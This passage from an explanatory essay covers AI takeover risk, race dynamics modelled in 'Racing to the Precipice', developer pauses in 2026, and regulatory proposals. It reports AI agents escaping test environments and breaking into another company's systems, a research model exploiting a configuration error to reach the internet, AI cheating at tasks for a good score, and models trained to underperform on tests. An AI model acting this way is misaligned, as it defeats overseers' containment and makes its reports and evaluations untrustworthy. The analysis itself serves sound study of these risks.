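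Near-certainty requires every premise to be almost beyond doubt. If you gave each of the five an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. For that chance to reach 98%, each premise would need a probability of about 99.6%. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* similarly accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the claim that it is more than 98% likely. The objections are good reasons to reject that level of confidence, but they don't show that the risk is small. An AI could do catastrophic harm even if some of the premises were false.

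### What the July 2026 incident shows

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* reports that in July 2026 the company's AI agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Häggström, in *Going rogue*, called this the clearest warning shot so far. Experts quoted in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* disagreed about whether the AI had "gone rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, said it had simply cheated at its task. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, thought the term fit because the AI's behavior was so different from what OpenAI intended, but not in the sense that the AI had malicious goals of its own.

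The incident supports Russell's side of the argument with LeCun, because the agents did something seriously harmful in pursuit of an ordinary goal. It also shows that a leading developer could not reliably contain its own systems. But it is not evidence that the agents had long-term plans or could have survived an attempt to shut them down, and it does not establish how a superintelligence would behave. The damage the companies disclosed was limited, so the incident looks like a deviation on the scale of *Signals in the Noise*. It is also the kind of early failure that Barak predicts.

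### Using AI to speed up safety research

In the timetable for the 12-month safety problem, AI helped only with capabilities. Suppose instead that nine of the 12 months are spent on coding and experiments, which AI can do ten times as fast, and the other three on human judgment and discussion. The work then takes 3.9 months. If AI progress is three times as fast as today, the model arrives after four months, so the solution is ready just in time. At ten times today's pace, the solution is still almost three months late.

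Leike is hopeful about this approach because developers only have to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. People could still understand its work, and it could then help align more capable successors. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of the code for Anthropic's alignment research and running standard experiments mostly on its own. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had.

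The harder part is work whose quality nobody can easily measure. Leike says his team spent much of 2025 on methods for overseeing such tasks and made little progress. He suggests letting AI try many ideas, keeping the interesting results and repeating the experiments behind them. A reader of his essay objected that copies of one model may all make the same mistake, whereas human science corrects itself because different groups make different ones. The July incident suggests that an AI that will break rules to get a good score might also produce safety research that looks convincing but is wrong.

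Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell its correct solutions from incorrect ones. This seems too strong as a general claim, because people can test many partial solutions on existing models. AI may well go through a stage when it is very useful for safety research but not yet able to take over. A fast takeoff would make that stage short, so using AI to help solve alignment works best if developers slow down during it, which competition may make difficult.

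### Slow physics and uneven abilities

An AI outside human control would still need time to do many kinds of harm. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that no amount of intelligence can eliminate the time needed to learn from experiments. It recommends restricting what AI systems can do and which secrets they can learn, rather than how intelligent they are. New weapons and factories also need materials and machines, and slow adoption by hospitals and other institutions would limit AI's direct effects. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an ASI would use simulations, learn more from existing data and begin by building faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could save a lot of time but doubts it would make inventions such as microscopic self-replicating factories easy.

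Physical delays can also slow defenses. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. In cybersecurity, AI could find and repair weaknesses as quickly as it exploits them, although organizations may be slow to install the repairs. The protection that slow physical processes offer therefore depends on the kind of attack.

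AI could also become superhuman in mathematics or cybersecurity long before most other fields, which Chan and colleagues think would give society more time to respond. An AI that is brilliant at proofs but poor at strategy, like the models of 2026, would find it much harder to take over. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that more limited systems can also be hard to control if people use them widely or let them make important decisions. The extra time would be short if AI research were among the first fields AI mastered and this let it quickly overcome its weaknesses in the others.

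## Why competition makes it hard to slow down

A company that slows down to make its AI safer may lose to a rival that does not. If every company fears this, all of them may take risks that none would take without competitors. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned this argument into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

### A race between two teams

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, that chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ. Each also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is

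score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, however careful the losers were. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, e and µ are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time. If one team then lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%, which is worth about 0.01 to it. The cut also makes its AI slightly more dangerous, but this hurts the team only in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so the expected loss is about 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting safety,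 and the other team has the same reason to do so.

Winning is worth less as the winner's AI becomes more dangerous. Once both safety levels have fallen to 0.5, a further cut of 0.01 gains a team 0.005 and costs it 0.005, so both stop. Each still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%, and each team's expected payoff has halved from 0.5 to 0.25. Economists call this resting point a Nash equilibrium, because neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. With n teams that know nothing about capabilities, the safety level at this point is

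s = µ / (e × n)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

### More teams and more information

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
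| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. The race is safer when the teams are less hostile to each other.

More surprisingly, a leader takes more risk when it knows a rival is close behind. Suppose two hostile teams know that their capabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. The weaker team could drop all its precautions and score 0.6. To stay ahead, the stronger team can keep a safety level of only 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. If the weaker team's capability were 0.2, the stronger team could keep a safety level of 0.5. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones gamble by cutting precautions.

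µ determines how much capability matters compared with taking risks. Doubling µ from 1 to 2 reduces the risk from two hostile teams to zero if they know neither team's capability, and from 67% to 42% if they know both. When µ is high enough and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams even makes the race safer, because the winner is more likely to be a very capable team that didn't need to take risks.

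Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them and favoring kinds of research in which teams gain little by being reckless. They admit that secrecy, which often lowers the risk in their model, could also make it harder for teams to trust one another.

### Disputed assumptions

The model assumes a single race with one winner, a disaster equally bad for everyone, and precautions that always slow development. The last assumption is only partly true. A coding agent that cheats on tests is a worse product, so some alignment work helps a company compete.

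*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many rounds, in which careful teams pay extra and move more slowly, while only careless teams bear the risk. This gives a company a selfish reason to be careful. The assumption that only careless teams bear the risk fits a lawsuit or a ruined reputation quite well, but not a loss of control that harms everybody.

Later work also reaches a different result about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and a disaster would hurt both. The firms race forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high. Holding back is harder when they can't see each other's capabilities. The two results are compatible, because in a single race a team can use what it learns only to decide how much risk to take. Over a longer period, it can also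 check whether its rival is still holding back, and speed up if it isn't.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the incentive to race into impatience, the danger each firm imposes on others, and the contest to be first. Merging all the competitors into one company would end the contest, but that company might still be impatient.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave as race models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but each participant who chose it accumulated a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Unsafe choices came partly from a taste for risk, but also from early habits, the opponent's behavior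 and fear of falling behind. A game with small stakes can't show how a company would act if it believed that everyone might die, but the opponent's influence suggests that visible restraint by one side could encourage restraint by the other.

### How a short lead could become a lasting one

Being first matters most if it gives the winner a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let one project dominate the world. An intelligence explosion might turn a small lead into such an advantage.

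Suppose a company is three months ahead of its closest rival. If it automates its research and improves ten times as fast, then by the time the rival automates its own research, the leader will have made progress that would take 30 months at today's pace. Even if the rival then speeds up just as much, it will still face a far more capable AI than it would today.

This lead would not last by itself, because the rival would catch up as the leader approached the limits of the technology. The leader would therefore have to use its advantage while it had one. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. They add that this prospect could tempt rivals to strike first or threaten to.

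In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, others would sabotage it, starting with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and going as far as physical attacks on its data centers. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter every state from trying.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing, because a nuclear attack is hard to miss, while a software intelligence explosion could begin unnoticed inside existing data centers. A government that couldn't tell how far a rival had got might attack a harmless project, or wait until sabotage no longer worked. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that countries decide and make clear in advance whether and how they would deter others from scaling up automated AI research.

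So far, followers have caught up quickly. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate by Edwards and Emberson that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic and OpenAI were level at the top of the ECI in November. This is strong evidence that no public model gives its developer a decisive lead now. It is weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because if progress were ten times faster, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. Followers also learn a lot from the leader's products and papers, which the leader could stop releasing. Even if the leader pulled further ahead, better AI would not immediately give it better weapons.

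### What OpenAI did in 2026

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026 without waiting for its rivals. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28. According to the same paper, the stricter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone used about 20% as much compute as the work it covered.

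OpenAI's second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1 and covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), monitors had detected a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, reports that the alarm went off within 15 minutes and that OpenAI decided not to resume the training run involved. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, acknowledged that the company's stricter requirements slow down releases.

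These decisions count against the crudest version of the race argument, in which no company can risk stopping. But the two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and OpenAI was back at the top of the ECI by November. They also followed incidents that had damaged OpenAI. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) mentions resignations and public warnings from former researchers, and in November California sued the company over at least 80 escapes by its agents. The pauses therefore fit the model in *To regulate or not*, where careless teams suffer the consequences of their own risks. They are weaker evidence about whether a company would stop for a year over a danger it shared with everyone else.

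During the first pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it withdrew the promise in February, partly out of concern about what would happen if only one developer paused. After its own models escaped from test environments, however, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended nonessential training, according to 北京商报.

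### Developers who ask for limits

By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a moderate slowdown, and Altman had publicly supported him, according to 北京商报. Altman also told his staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui notes that agreement could be difficult. That month OpenAI said it would push for international standards on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

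In the December podcast where he described humanity as close to the singularity, Altman said he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and that there would have to be limits on "how fast and how far that is allowed to go". Sanders reports that Altman also wants governments to limit how much more intelligent than people AI may become, so that people can still understand it and predict what will happen. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed such a limit a week earlier. Altman called himself a natural accelerationist who had reached this conclusion with regret.

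In the race model, a team can sincerely prefer that everyone slow down and still refuse to do so alone, so the two companies are not necessarily hypocritical for continuing to build more capable models. Stanciuc quotes Altman as asking for "common limits", which fits this explanation, but a company that wanted credit for caution while counting on its rivals to refuse could say the same thing. Support for a specific rule with penalties that applied to the company itself would be better evidence of sincerity.

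The main American agreement so far has no such penalties. In late September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

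### What the proposals would require

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Governments would need a legal definition of superintelligence, which is difficult because researchers don't agree on one. They would also need to stop companies well before the forbidden level, since nobody can be sure before a training run how capable the model will be. Someone would also have to decide when the two conditions had been met.

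Chan and colleagues start with a less drastic measure, requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. Reports could include AI's share of research contributions, the growth of algorithmic efficiency, and how spending is divided among staff, experiments and AI researchers. Existing rules either don't properly cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify what to report. Outside auditors could check the figures, and some could work inside the companies, as inspectors do at American nuclear plants. However, *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that companies may take more risks when they can see how close their rivals are. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid much of this problem.

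Governments could also limit how fast AI's capabilities increase. ECI scores rose 44 points in about two and a half years between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5.2. Under a limit of ten points a year, that rise would have taken almost four and a half years. But the ECI would be a poor basis for a law, because equal numbers of points may not represent equal improvements, and a company could train its model to do badly on the tests or concentrate on abilities the tests don't measure. Regulators might find it easier to limit the compute that companies use for automated research. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing ways to pause particular research workloads in data centers.

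An agreement between companies or countries could make everyone in the race better off. In the example with two hostile teams who know nothing about capabilities, each team's expected payoff doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 if both maintain complete safety. But a team that secretly lowered its safety level to 0.82 would win two races in three and raise its payoff to 0.54, while its honest rival's payoff would fall to 0.33. Cheating gains the team only 0.04, so a small penalty would deter it if detection were certain. If inspectors caught only one cheat in ten, the penalty would have to be more than ten times the gain.

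Verification is therefore essential, and Chan and colleagues recommend funding research on it now. Inspectors can count chips and visit data centers, but would find it much harder to tell whether the chips were being used to serve customers or to design a better AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that racing encourages secrecy, which would make inspection harder still. It also cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, although only a few developers today have enough compute to compete at the frontier. The political obstacle may be larger than the technical one. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president rejected such cooperation despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping.

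Some campaigners have turned to the courts instead. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that they are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, citing warnings by the companies' own leaders. They would have to persuade a judge that those laws justify stopping an entire line of research. If they succeeded, the order would bind all five leading competitors, so none would lose ground to the others, but it would not bind developers in China.

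### The case against slowing down

Even a successful slowdown would delay the benefits of AI. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other benefits forward by years or decades. If AI could save a million lives a year, a two-year delay would lose two million lives. In a world of eight billion people, that delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 0.025 percentage points. If AI could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, the delay would have to reduce the risk by more than 1.5 points. This calculation counts only people alive today, and people who also care about future generations would accept a longer delay. Someone who thinks a delay would not reduce the risk would expect it only to lose lives.

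A pause might not reduce the risk if rivals continued. If one of the two teams in the race model chooses complete safety while the other stays at 0.5, the careful team wins only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%. A pause by the leader also lets rivals get closer, and in the version of the model where every team knows the others' capabilities, a smaller lead means less caution. This is a strong argument against a long pause by one company, but a much weaker one against a short pause to fix a known fault, which OpenAI survived twice, or against rules that bind every leading developer.

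Governments could also abuse the power to slow AI down. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government hold back every company except one it favored. A government that controlled the only project allowed to continue might gain the advantage over its citizens and rivals that the rules were supposed to prevent. Published criteria and independent auditors would make such favoritism easier to detect, but they would help less if the government kept its own project secret.
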